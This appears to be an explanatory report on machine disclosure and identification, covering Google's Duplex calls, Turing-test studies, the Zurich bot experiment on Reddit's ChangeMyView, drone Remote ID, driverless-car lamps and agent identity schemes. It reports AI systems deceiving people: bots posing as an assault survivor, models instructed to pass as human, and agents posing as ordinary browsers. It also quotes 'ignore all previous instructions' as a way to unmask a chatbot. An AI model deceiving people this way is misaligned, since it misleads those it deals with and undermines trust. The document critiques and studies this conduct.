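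The most direct complaint is that the calls deceived the people who took them. A company can deceive people without saying anything false. A listener who hears a voice say "um" on the telephone has good reason to think that a person is speaking, and a company that knows this and keeps quiet is relying on her mistake. American consumer law treats silence similarly. Hartzog (2015) explains in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* that an omission can count as a deceptive trade practice if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment.

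A defender of Duplex would argue that the call did the salon no harm, since it got a real customer at a time that suited it. If the service is as good, perhaps it doesn't matter whether the caller is a human or a machine. If that were true in general, there would be no reason to require machines to identify themselves.

Google's own experience suggests that the people answering did care whether the caller was a machine. *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) reports that Scott Huffman, a Google vice president, told reporters people used to hang up on an early, clumsy version. Some of them may have disliked the bad voice more than talking to a machine. Still, it is hard to argue both that listeners don't care who is calling and that they would hang up if told. A receptionist is also entitled to decide what she cares about. If she would have given a machine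 thirty seconds but gave the supposed customer three minutes, the caller got the extra time by letting her believe it was human.

By late June 2018, Duplex was opening its calls with lines such as "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." In a demonstration, a reporter playing a restaurant employee objected to the recording. Duplex promised a call back on an unrecorded line, and a human operator rang within minutes. Duplex still said "um", so it met the second part of Walsh's law but not the first. That seems good enough for a short call, because an "um" does not mislead someone who has just heard that the caller is automated. It would be less adequate for a companion that someone talks to every night for a year.

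Disclosure may also expose useful machines to prejudice. Leviathan and Matias pointed out that Duplex could make calls for people who are hard of hearing or don't speak the local language. If a restaurant hangs up on every machine, these customers can't book a table this way. People sometimes hide facts about themselves to avoid prejudice, and few would blame a job applicant for leaving her age off her CV.

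But the applicant is hiding a fact about herself from people who might wrong her. Prejudice against a booking program does not wrong the program, though it may wrong the customer. The remedy for that is for the program to say more, for example that it is calling for someone who cannot use the telephone. A restaurant that still hung up would be behaving badly, but that would not justify misleading every other restaurant. This objection narrows the duty by giving designers a reason to word the disclosure carefully and keep it short. Experiments are needed to find out how many people hang up on a well-worded disclosure.

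Disclosure has not stopped Google from expanding its automated calls. The company extended them to home services such as roofing in the summer of 2026, and the assistant still introduces itself as an automated system, according to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026). Businesses can opt out by telling the caller to stop, according to Google's support page. The opt-out makes the disclosure more useful, because a person who learns that she is talking to a machine can then stop the calls.

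### Can people tell for themselves?

People also need to know whether they are dealing with a machine to judge how far to trust it. A person who recommends a dentist has presumably been that dentist's patient and may lose a friend if the advice is bad, but neither is true of a program. Hartzog's examples include bots on the dating app Tinder that posed as real people and tried to get users' credit card details. He also notes that popular ideas of what robots can do come largely from films, so people may expect too much of a machine even when they know it is one.

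A legal duty to disclose would be unnecessary if people could recognize a machine by paying attention. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested whether they can, and an extended version appeared the following year as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Following Turing's design, an interrogator exchanged text messages on a split screen with a person and a machine, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The interrogators were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who played about a thousand games in total.

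The machines were ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and three large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. All the language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some also had a "persona" to play, an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. A machine passed if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human.

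| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5-minute games | Chosen as the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

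Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person almost three times out of four. ELIZA's low scores show that they were not simply guessing. In a later experiment with 205 people, interrogators who had three times as long still could not reliably pick out the person. People who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots did no better than anyone else.

Typing nonsense, or commands like "ignore all previous instructions", helped people most in telling machines from humans. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who tried these tricks may simply have been better at telling the two apart. Even if the tricks work, they are a poor substitute for disclosure, because anyone relying on them in ordinary life would have to try them on every stranger.

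The persona made a large difference to these results, so a chatbot with ordinary instructions may be easier to spot. The conversations were also all in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a similar test of systems that listen and speak. None of them passed, while listeners judged real English conversations human up to 87% of the time. People with more experience of AI did better in that test, so practice may help people recognise machine voices. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports a text test in Finnish, gives little sign that a smaller language protects its speakers. Judges in 36 games got 17 final answers right and 16 wrong, and were undecided in the other three.

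In one respect, recognizing a machine is harder in daily life than in the laboratory. The interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, and they could compare it with a human. Someone reading a message from a stranger has neither advantage and usually isn't looking for a machine.

Requiring a machine to answer truthfully only when asked would be too weak, because many people would not ask. In the five-minute games, interrogators asked directly in only 19% of cases, although their whole task was to find the machine. People who suspect nothing will ask less often. If users cannot detect an undisclosed machine, they also cannot report it, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss most breaches.

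### The bots on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its rules forbid undisclosed AI content. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* recounts how a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025, to see whether the replies could change people's minds. According to The Decoder, the bots wrote 1,783 comments without users noticing.

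404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that some bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers also gave the bots a guess at the other user's gender, age, location, ethnicity and politics, based on that user's past posts. These personalised replies had the highest success rate, 18%, but that figure deserves little weight because it comes from the researchers themselves, who then decided not to publish the study.

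The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards, and they made it public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they also filed a complaint with the university. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had warned the team beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, a spokesperson told 404 Media. The committee later issued a formal warning. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, written by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias for a coalition of independent technology researchers, called the experiment plainly unethical.

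According to Notebookcheck, the researchers replied that the lack of field experiments on AI persuasion was an unacceptable gap in knowledge. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone without their consent.

Much of this anger was about research without consent, and much of it was about the invented survivor. Both would have been wrong even if graduate students had typed every word. But suppose a lobby group had run the bots, with no experiment and no life stories, only arguments about tax. The users would still have had a complaint, because they had agreed to a conversation with other people. "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI," the moderators wrote in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

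A good argument about tax is equally good whoever makes it, so a user who wanted only arguments lost nothing. But people on such a forum also give strangers patience and candour, partly because they think the strangers are giving the same back. Some of what they read is also testimony, and a statement such as "I was assaulted, and this is how the police treated me" is evidence only if it happened to somebody. If a bot had disclosed that it was a bot, it could still have argued about policing, but nobody would have believed that it had been assaulted.

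Consent matters more as a relationship deepens. Someone who books a plumber through a chatbot has agreed to get his boiler mended. Walsh's article in The Conversation, *Is that a human or machine driving?*, gives the example of a man who has been flirting for a month on a dating site. He has agreed to get to know a person, and if there is no such person, he hasn't consented to what is actually happening.

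The same reasoning explains why play and fiction can be exempt. Walsh concedes that a machine pretending to be human might make interactive stories more engaging. The people in Jones and Bergen's games were happy to let a machine try to fool them because the rules told them that it would. In such cases, the duty is only to disclose the machine before the pretence begins and to give people some way to step outside it, much as the British drafters wanted people to be able to lift the curtain.

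Small children and people with dementia are harder cases. Walsh mentions his five-year-old daughter, whose doll answered questions through a phone, and Paro, a robot seal used in dementia care. He allows that robots might be better carers and companions for the elderly if they pretended to be human. A patient who forgets within minutes that her visitor is a machine cannot agree to the pretence as a game player can, and repeatedly reminding her might be cruel. A relative could decide for her, as relatives do about medical treatment. That may be the kindest arrangement, but the duty to disclose would then be owed to the relative instead of the patient.

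### Half human, half machine

In May 2019 a waiter at a Thai restaurant in California answered a call that his phone displayed as "Google Assistant". The caller was a call-centre worker with an Irish accent who wanted a table for two. When asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and said he wasn't, but the waiter still believed he was a machine and was impressed by how human it sounded. Google told The New York Times that a human began about a quarter of the calls made by Duplex, its booking service, and stepped in at some point in about 15% of those that began with the machine (*Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*, 2019).

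Neither "human" nor "machine" describes such a service accurately. On the telephone this is fairly easy to fix, because either a person or a program is speaking at any moment, and the disclosure can change when the speaker does. Written work is harder to label. The Zurich team read and approved every bot comment before posting it, but the comments were still dishonest, because the survivor who supposedly wrote one of them did not exist. When a doctor drafts a letter with a chatbot, checks it and signs it, her patient correctly believes that she takes responsibility for it.

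A workable rule would require disclosure when a reasonable person would otherwise wrongly believe that a human is talking to them or speaking from experience. It would not cover most spelling checkers or earnings reports. Work produced partly by people and partly by machines is therefore a reason to narrow the duty to disclose, but not to drop it.

People can also mistake a human for a machine. Walsh once explained to a friend how a self-service checkout might recognise fruit by colour and shape, until the friend pointed to a screen showing the human operator who was doing it. Hartzog describes research in which children told a robot secrets that they would not tell their parents or teachers. The robot seemed autonomous, but somebody was operating it remotely. A child who confides in a toy while an adult listens has at least as much reason to object as a receptionist who chats to a program,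 but Walsh's law, as he worded it, would not help the child.

### Counterfeit people

The arguments so far concern the person who deals with the machine, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about everyone else. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called machines that pass for human online "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to ban both making them and passing them on. He thought the fakes would do enormous damage to human trust even if people learned to expose them. He also feared for democracy, which he said depends on the informed consent of the governed, because whoever controls the counterfeits could control people through their fears and temptations.

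Dennett modeled his remedy on banknotes, which carry a pattern that makes them hard to copy. Computer scientists could build similar marks into AI output, and phones and computers could warn their users when they detected one. He wanted "horrific penalties" for removing the marks. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) reproduces a passage in which Dennett also endorsed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's call for a law that would make AI disclose that it is AI.

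The comparison with money reveals a harm that the other arguments miss, which is that real people come under suspicion when machines pass as human. A shopkeeper who has taken one forged note checks the good ones more closely, and honest customers have to put up with it. Since the Zurich experiment, a real survivor who posts on ChangeMyView faces readers who wonder whether she exists. In Jones and Bergen's games, every time a machine won, an interrogator had rejected a real person. Interrogators had to choose between the two, so the games exaggerate how often this would happen elsewhere, but they still show that the confusion harms real people.

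This also strengthens the case that the difference between human and machine matters even when the service is good. The receptionist at the salon may not mind, but other people will find it harder to be believed if machines can pass for human whenever it suits their owners.

Dennett offered a prediction but no measurements of declining trust. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist. A more detailed critique on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions separates the worry about trust from the worry about power. It notes that rulers often punished forgers for threatening their control of the money supply, and not always for damaging trust. The post also speculates that well-educated people dislike counterfeit people partly because AI erodes their own advantages. That may be true, but as the author acknowledges, it has no bearing on whether Dennett was right.

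The point about power is a stronger objection. The author observes that many kinds of AI can threaten people's freedom without seeming human. A chatbot that identifies itself at the start of every conversation can still flatter and mislead millions of people on behalf of the company that owns it. Disclosure protects trust between people much better than it protects democracy from the owners of the machines. Dennett's proposed ban on creating such systems also looks too broad, since a chatbot that says what it is isn't a counterfeit person.

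Swindlers will not disclose that they are using a machine. If all honest machines identify themselves, people may assume that a caller who discloses nothing is human, which would help the swindlers. Dennett tried to address this by putting his watermark in the technology, where an individual user would find it difficult to remove, but he conceded that it would not be foolproof. A duty that only honest companies obey still has some value, because they make a great many calls, but the absence of a disclosure does not prove that a caller is human.

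### If a machine had a life of its own

Some of Dennett's readers accused him of inconsistency. He had long held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as though it does. They asked why a chatbot that meets this test should count as a counterfeit person. His defenders on Daily Nous answered that having beliefs is not enough to make something a person, and that Dennett never claimed it was. This seems right, and it means the case for disclosure still applies to machines that merely behave as if they had minds.

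But if a machine one day had feelings and interests that mattered morally, Rotenberg's complaint that drones enjoy a privacy only people should have would not apply to it. Making it tell every stranger what it was would begin to resemble making members of a minority wear badges. People are not entitled to demand a stranger's ancestry or medical history merely because they are curious or would treat the stranger differently if they knew.

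If a machine had moral standing, this objection would defeat the general duty to say that it is a machine, but it would not permit the machine to deceive people. A person may keep her past private, but she may not win an argument by falsely claiming that she was assaulted, and she owes a lover some facts that she doesn't owe a waiter. A machine with moral standing would have the same obligations. Its standing also would not remove the worry about power because, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, people already have reason to fear large groups of human persuaders working for the powerful.

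Nobody has shown that any present machine has the standing to claim privacy. Until somebody does, a claim to privacy on a machine's behalf will usually come from the company that owns it, and the company will have its own reasons for wanting people to think they are talking to a human.

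## How can people find out which machine acted and who answers for it?

Suppose an automated caller discloses, as it should, that it is a machine, and then books a plumber to mend a boiler at an address that doesn't exist. The plumber loses a morning's work and wants to bill somebody for it, but can't work out whom to bill from knowing only that the caller was a machine.

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, Pasquale proposes a rule that would help the plumber. The rule, the last of four laws addressed to the people who build robots, requires robotic systems and AI to "always indicate the identity of their creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s)". The plumber might need any of these parties. The creator answers for software that accepted a false address, the controller answers for the instruction that set off the call, and the owner may be the only one with insurance.

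Pasquale had in mind "out of control" robots that escape their makers. Such accidents may be unavoidable, he writes, but some person or entity should still be responsible for them. He expects that a duty to name that party would discourage projects as dangerous as unregulated bioengineering of viruses. *Humanizing Automation*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his work, takes the law to mean that the makers and owners of a driverless car cannot escape liability by blaming the car.

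To deal with tampering, he would require the original creator to limit how the machine's code can change and to build in a record of what influenced it, like the event recorder in a car. Anyone who hacks past those limits becomes responsible for what the machine does next. Without such a record, the plumber may be able to trace the machine only to its owner, who was also a victim of the hacker.

The law does not specify who should be able to read a machine's identity, or from how far away. A hobbyist could comply by painting her name and address on her drone, which would let neighbours identify her but could also show a burglar where she lives while she is out. Most practical disputes are about how to trace a mark on a machine to a name, and who may do so.

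### Numbers, registers, signals and signatures

The cheapest method is to put a number on the outside of the machine. American drone owners have to label their aircraft with a registration number, but a drone in the air is too small and too far away for anyone to read it. *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), a ruling on drone identification by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) admitting this. A painted number suits a delivery robot that moves along a pavement at walking pace.

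Such a number also needs a register. Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020) describes a proposal from Silicon Valley Robotics, an industry association, for licence plates on robots in public spaces and a database of their owners and operators. The plate would identify the responsible organisation as well as the robot, so an injured cyclist could complain without looking anything up.

A machine too far away for anyone to read its plate can broadcast its number by radio. Software has no surface to paint and no fixed location, so engineers use digital signatures. A signature is a string of data that only the holder of a secret key could have produced, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A credential attaches verified facts to the key, such as the name of the agent's owner. Someone who wants the owner's name still depends on whoever keeps the records.

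### What a drone broadcasts

The United States has gone furthest in having machines broadcast their identity. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to develop standards for identifying drones and their operators remotely, and the agency issued its Remote ID rule in January 2021. The rule applies to most drones heavier than about 250 grams. Lighter hobby drones are generally exempt, though they can carry cameras.

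From take-off to shutdown, a standard drone must transmit its serial number, its position, altitude and speed, the position and altitude of its control station, the time, and any emergency such as a failing battery. Older drones can comply with an add-on module that transmits the take-off point instead of the control station. The signals use ordinary Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a phone with the right app can receive them. The challenger in the court case put their range at about a mile. The owner is not allowed to switch the broadcast off, and if it fails in flight the operator must land as soon as practicable.

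The owner's name is not in the broadcast. It sits in the FAA's registration records, and access to those depends on who is asking.

| Who is asking | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Anyone nearby with a phone | Serial number, flight data, and where the operator is |
| Most local police | The same, plus registration details requested through an intermediary |
| Police with approved direct access | Registration details from their own search |
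| The FAA | Everything in its own registration records |

The woman with a drone over her garden can therefore open an app and see a serial number, which means nothing to her, and the operator's location on a map. Although the system is meant to keep owners anonymous, the location is more useful to her at that moment than a name, because she can walk over and ask about the drone if the operator is two streets away. Anyone else can find the operator the same way, even if the operator is a fifteen-year-old alone in a park. If a company is flying the drone from another town, the map probably shows an office she has no reason to visit.

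### Who could look up the number

Airports had the most obvious need for such a system. The chief executive of Los Angeles International Airport said the airport had logged 205 reports of nearby drones since April 2016 and had managed to identify and contact the operator once, according to Defense Daily.

Remote ID did not immediately help the police. *Drones* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the tribal, state and local forces the office contacted knew little about the system or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was building a tool to give officers registration details but had no plan or timetable for releasing it. When people across the American Northeast reported "mystery drones" later that year, local police still could not search the registration data themselves, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection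 tool*.

By January 2026 the FAA had built the tool, which it calls DiSCVR. An authorised officer enters a serial or registration number and gets the matching record, if there is one. The tool does not detect drones or receive their signals, so somebody has to capture the number first. The FAA says the main benefit is ruling drones out, so that police can concentrate on those that may be breaking the rules. That is sensible for an officer guarding a stadium, but the neighbour may want to complain about a drone that is properly registered.

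Most police still have to go through an FAA agent or a fusion center, a regional office where federal and local agencies share intelligence. Direct access requires sponsorship and approval from the Department of Homeland Security. Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR* reports that the tool was active at 25 of 78 fusion centers in spring 2026 and that access is restricted partly because the records include data on young operators. Homeland Security had planned to finish a Remote ID app for police by the end of August 2025. GAO asked about it in January 2026 and still lists the recommendation as open.

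So anyone with a phone can find a drone's number, but it took about two years longer before even some police could match that number to a name.

### Brennan v. Dickson

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who also owns a drone shop, asked the D.C. Circuit to throw out the whole rule. He argued that it amounted to constant warrantless surveillance and violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The court refused in July 2022, saying it could not see "what could be private about flying a drone in the open air", where anyone can look up and watch.

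The court saw other differences between Remote ID and the tracking that American judges have condemned. The rule makes owners install a transmitter but does not authorise the police to use it to follow anyone. Flights are also short, and the FAA's survey found that hobbyists fly about seven times a month, for a total of 94 minutes a month. The signals therefore reveal far less about a person's life than weeks of mobile phone records would. The broadcast includes a serial number but no name, and only the FAA could match the two.

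Brennan lost partly because he had attacked the rule as a whole, so he had to show that no application of it could be lawful. His best example was a pilot who flies a drone from home, because broadcasting her control station's coordinates reveals her address even if the broadcast is called anonymous. The court answered that indoor flights are exempt and that nothing in the record showed people usually fly from hidden private places. It left pilots free to challenge particular uses of the rule later.

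Two of the facts that reassured the judges have since begun to change. Approved police officers can now match a number to a name themselves. The court also noted that the FAA had dropped a plan for companies to log flight data over the internet and store it, but in May 2026 the FAA told GAO that a forthcoming rule on long-distance drone flights would provide a path towards networked, real-time data on drones' locations. Neither change makes Remote ID unlawful, but a pilot who showed that officials had used it to follow her would have a stronger case than Brennan's.

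### Lights for driverless cars

A driverless car already has a number plate, so the debate has been over whether it should also signal that nobody is driving. The engineering body SAE International recommends marker lamps in turquoise, a colour that other vehicle lights do not use. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz received permission to fit them to cars in Nevada and to test cars in California.

Most people in Britain and the United States want self-driving vehicles to be identifiable. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys of the British and American public with one of 80 people professionally involved or interested in self-driving vehicles. In Britain 86% of the public agreed that it must be clear to other road users that a vehicle is driving itself, as did 78% in the United States, but only 46% of the experts agreed. The experts were a convenience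 sample, and nearly nine-tenths of them were men, so their exact figure is unreliable. Still, a gap of more than thirty points is unlikely to result from who happened to reply.

*Debate worth having should automated vehicles hide in plain sight*, a summary of the researchers' work by the mapping company HERE, lists arguments for and against labelling automated vehicles. A car under test makes everyone around it part of an experiment, and a label at least lets them know. Other drivers could also leave the car more room, which is close to Walsh's reason for wanting special plates. But people who recognise the car may treat it differently and spoil the data its makers are collecting. A label could also suggest that other drivers are to blame for a collision because they were warned.

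The worry about blame is the most serious of these, but a legislature could address it by specifying that a lamp changes nobody's legal duties. The worry about data is weaker because, although developers need to know how people behave around their cars, they can hardly expect those people to stay ignorant for the developers' benefit. The appeal to consent is also overstated, because a cyclist who notices a turquoise light in the next lane has not agreed to anything by learning that the car is driving itself.

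The experts who resisted labels did not oppose accountability in general. When asked, 77% of them rejected letting technology companies regulate self-driving vehicles themselves, compared with 30% of the British public and 25% of the American public. They seem to have thought that regulators had a greater need than other drivers to know about the cars.

*The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on 50 interviews to examine the likely attachments of supposedly self-sufficient cars to the world around them. A marker lamp rather reinforces the story of self-sufficiency, because it shows other people that the car is driving itself but gives them no information about the company, remote staff and maps it relies on.

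### A notice instead of a ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn. They knew whose car it was, but a traffic ticket is made out to a driver, and the car didn't have one.

Officers can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine. The Department of Motor Vehicles learns of the violation and can restrict or suspend the company's permit. This suits a fleet better than a ticket would, because one software fault can cause a thousand cars to make the same illegal turn, and a company could treat a thousand small fines as a running cost.

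The notice connects an officer to a company and the company to its regulator, but a cyclist who had to swerve during the U-turn has no part in that process. She can read the plate and complain, but she has to persuade somebody with the power to issue a notice that the incident happened. The Cruise case showed that a company that has been identified can still give regulators an incomplete account.

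### Robots on patrol

A police robot carries its owner's name in large letters, so a register adds little, but people who meet the robot still need to know who is giving it orders. The Policing Project, at New York University's law school, has drafted rules that allow only human operators to hold two-way conversations through a robot and require them to begin by identifying themselves and their agency. The rule does not cover general announcements in an emergency.

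An officer speaking through the robot's loudspeaker has to tell people that she is human and who she is, whereas a chatbot has to disclose that no human is there. The officer loses some privacy, but not much more than she would by wearing a badge, and a suspect should not have to guess whether a detective or a recording is questioning him.

Other parts of the draft deal with people who never speak to the robot. Human operators would decide where it patrols and how it deals with people, and an audit log would automatically record their commands. Agencies would generally have to announce patrol locations in advance and give reasons, because a force might send robots to some neighbourhoods and human officers to others, or station a robot outside a mosque or at a protest. The draft also suggests that people harmed by a violation might be able to sue, or that an independent body might act for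 them. These proposals go further than a nameplate because they would give somebody outside the police a record to examine.

### An identifier for each agent

Software is harder to tell apart than any of these machines. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note that someone may know she is dealing with an AI system but not which one. Naming the product does not solve this, since two copies of the same chatbot can behave quite differently if one has unusual instructions or an attacker has hijacked it. Chan and colleagues propose identifying the "instance", roughly a single chat session with a single user.

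Each ID would combine a unique string, like an aircraft's tail number, with a set of attributes. These could include a description of the system, its safety certificates, any earlier incidents, and links to other instances that created it or that it created. Different readers could see different attributes. For example, a shop might see only a certificate, and the user's verified name might be visible only to a government authority.

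In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a swindler sets up an agent, which starts several sub-agents at different companies and has each make scam calls. The telephone company stores every sub-agent's ID with the record of its calls. When victims complain, the police use the IDs to find the original agent, and the firm running it helps them identify the swindler. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably have traced the internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time. A swindler could also run agents on his own computer and give them no IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect callers without one.

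An ID is useful only if it is hard to fake. Somebody might alter a genuine ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach another agent's ID to their own agent. Encryption, digital signatures and methods that tie an ID to a particular output can defend against these attacks, but they don't ensure that the information in the ID is accurate. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released new versions of its model GPT-4 without updating the system's published description, so even a perfectly secure ID could have led to outdated information.

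*IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited trials, for agents that make large payments or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. The paper appeared when agents were a novelty. Engineers have since built several parts of the scheme, but not the part the plumber needs most.

### What a signature proves

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent can identify itself to a website. It is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and its authors work at Cloudflare and Google. The company that provides the agent holds a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. Every request from the agent carries that address and a signature made with the secret key. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can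 then recognise, limit or block requests from the same source.

Until now, many websites have relied on a line of text in which the visitor describes its own software, and anyone can write anything there. The signature improves on that, but Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or whether it is benign. An agent's provider can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is for honest companies that want websites to recognise them. It does not identify the human user, whereas EU guidance has agents name the person they act for.

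Other projects try to reach that person. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype register for AI programs that contribute to scientific papers. Each program has a permanent number and a public page listing its model, its version, its works and the human operator linked to it. A journal could check the number when a paper arrives. This is close to a small-scale version of Pasquale's law. Scientists have a reason to register that the owner of a nuisance caller does not, because they usually want credit for their work.

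NIST, the American standards agency, has asked the same questions about business software. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a single task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the aim is to trace each action to the agent and then to the human who authorised it to act. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's paper drew over 600 formal responses. The paper's questions about identification concern agents inside an organisation's own systems, so a bank that adopted the resulting standards would know which employee had set an agent to work, but a customer would know only if the bank told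 them.

### What agents on the market do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Makers of business software generally left disclosure to their customers. Seven agents had published stable descriptions and network addresses that websites could use to verify them, and six appeared to websites as an ordinary browser on a home or local connection. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

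Staufer and colleagues read public documents and did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their makers have documented. Only four companies sent substantive comments on the entries. The study's summary that most agents "do not disclose" slightly overstates the evidence. The evidence is better for the six agents that pose as browsers, because the documents describe them doing so. Signing may have spread since the study. A personal blog's guide, *web-bot-auth*, lists Google as experimenting with signatures and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud service and Vercel as checking them.

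Firms disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Comet, its browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has defended ignoring websites' instructions to automated visitors by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". The comparison has some merit, since a person who sends her secretary to buy shoes needn't tell the shop. But the shop can see the secretary, question him, and turn him away if he comes back too often. A website can't reliably do this if, as Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, operators can no longer tell a human visitor from an agent or a program copying their pages.

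### What identification costs

A drone's signal poses the most obvious risk to owners who fly from home, but it can put others at risk too. If a woman uses a drone to film how the police handle a demonstration, the signal gives her position to the officers she is filming. Even those who cannot look up her name can then find her.

Speech raises the same difficulty for software. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law under which officials had fined Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. If McIntyre had an agent write and post her leaflet today, a rule linking every agent to a verified owner would take away the anonymity she had on paper. Readers can reasonably want to know that a program posted the leaflet, but they don't need her address to judge its argument about school taxes.

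Chan and colleagues focus on payments and contact with people, which would exempt much ordinary writing, but they count online messaging as contact, so the woman with the leaflet would not clearly be exempt. Scale is probably the better test. She does little harm by staying anonymous, but when someone's agent starts ten thousand others, each posing as a different invented neighbour, readers are entitled to know that one person is behind them. A rule could exempt people who post little and require a traceable owner above some volume of messages, although determined people would divide their agents into smaller batches to stay below the limit.

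A forged ID can implicate an innocent person. Drones don't have to broadcast a digital signature, so someone with a programmable radio could transmit another drone's serial number. Even a genuine number shows only which drone flew, and the registered owner may have lent it to someone else. Chan and colleagues would not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. They warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs may accuse users who lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong.

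Finally, a permanent identifier lets strangers build up a history of an agent's activity. Websites could share what they record under an agent's ID, as advertisers do with cookies, the small files used to track people from site to site. If an assistant shops, books doctors and answers letters for years, those records would reveal a lot about its user, even if none contained her name. Chan and colleagues add that businesses and political campaigns might try to influence the assistant instead of the person. Short-lived identifiers would reduce the danger but make it harder for a victim to link an agent to earlier complaints.

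### Leaving the names with the authorities

Remote ID lets everyone see a drone's number but lets only officials see the name attached to it. This protects the teenager from an angry neighbour who might search for the name online, and it keeps most companies and strangers from connecting a number to a person. Officials also have to check the number first, which helps prevent anyone from confronting the wrong person. Chan and colleagues' hidden attributes would protect the users of software agents in the same way.

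The woman in the garden then depends on officials at every step. The drone broadcasts its signal only during the flight, and the FAA told the public in 2021 that it had no plans to collect or keep the broadcasts. Unless she writes down the serial number during the flight, it is lost before an officer arrives. Even if she has the number, her local police may need to ask a fusion center about it, and may reasonably decide that ten minutes over a lawn does not justify the trouble. Not storing flight data protects pilots from surveillance, but it also deprives her of evidence. She is worst off when the drone belongs to the police, because she then has to rely on the people she wants to question to look up the number.

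Britain's car register, the model for the British robot principles, is less strict. Anyone who can show "reasonable cause", such as tracing the person responsible for an accident, can apply for the name of a car's registered keeper. Private parking companies also use the register to send millions of demands for payment, so it is not free of abuse. But an injured person can apply for the keeper's name without waiting for the police to investigate.

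A drone register could protect owners' privacy better than that and still help her. Whoever runs it could forward her question to the owner, allow two weeks for a reply, and release the owner's name only if none came. Commercial operators have no home address to protect, so the register could publish their names from the start.

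## When does the law require a machine to identify itself?

Laws on identification mostly require a machine to disclose only that it is a machine, though some rules, like Remote ID for drones, require more. They differ widely on which machines must disclose this and to whom. Officials in Europe have also begun to ask that software agents name the person they work for.

### California's bot law

California passed an early bot disclosure law in 2018, a few months after Google demonstrated Duplex, and it took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about whether it is human, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. People who disclose that they are using a bot are not liable under the law.

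The bill was originally much broader. Lamo and Calo (2019) report in *Regulating Bot Speech* that the state Senate voted for a version that covered any bot used "with the intention of misleading". The state Assembly then narrowed it to commerce and elections.

The final wording does not cover most of the bots that have caused trouble. It applies only online, so it would not have covered Duplex's telephone call to the hair salon. Nor would it have covered the Zurich team's bots on ChangeMyView, because they were not selling anything or campaigning in an election. It would cover a lobby group's bots arguing about tax on the same forum only if the group was trying to sway a vote.

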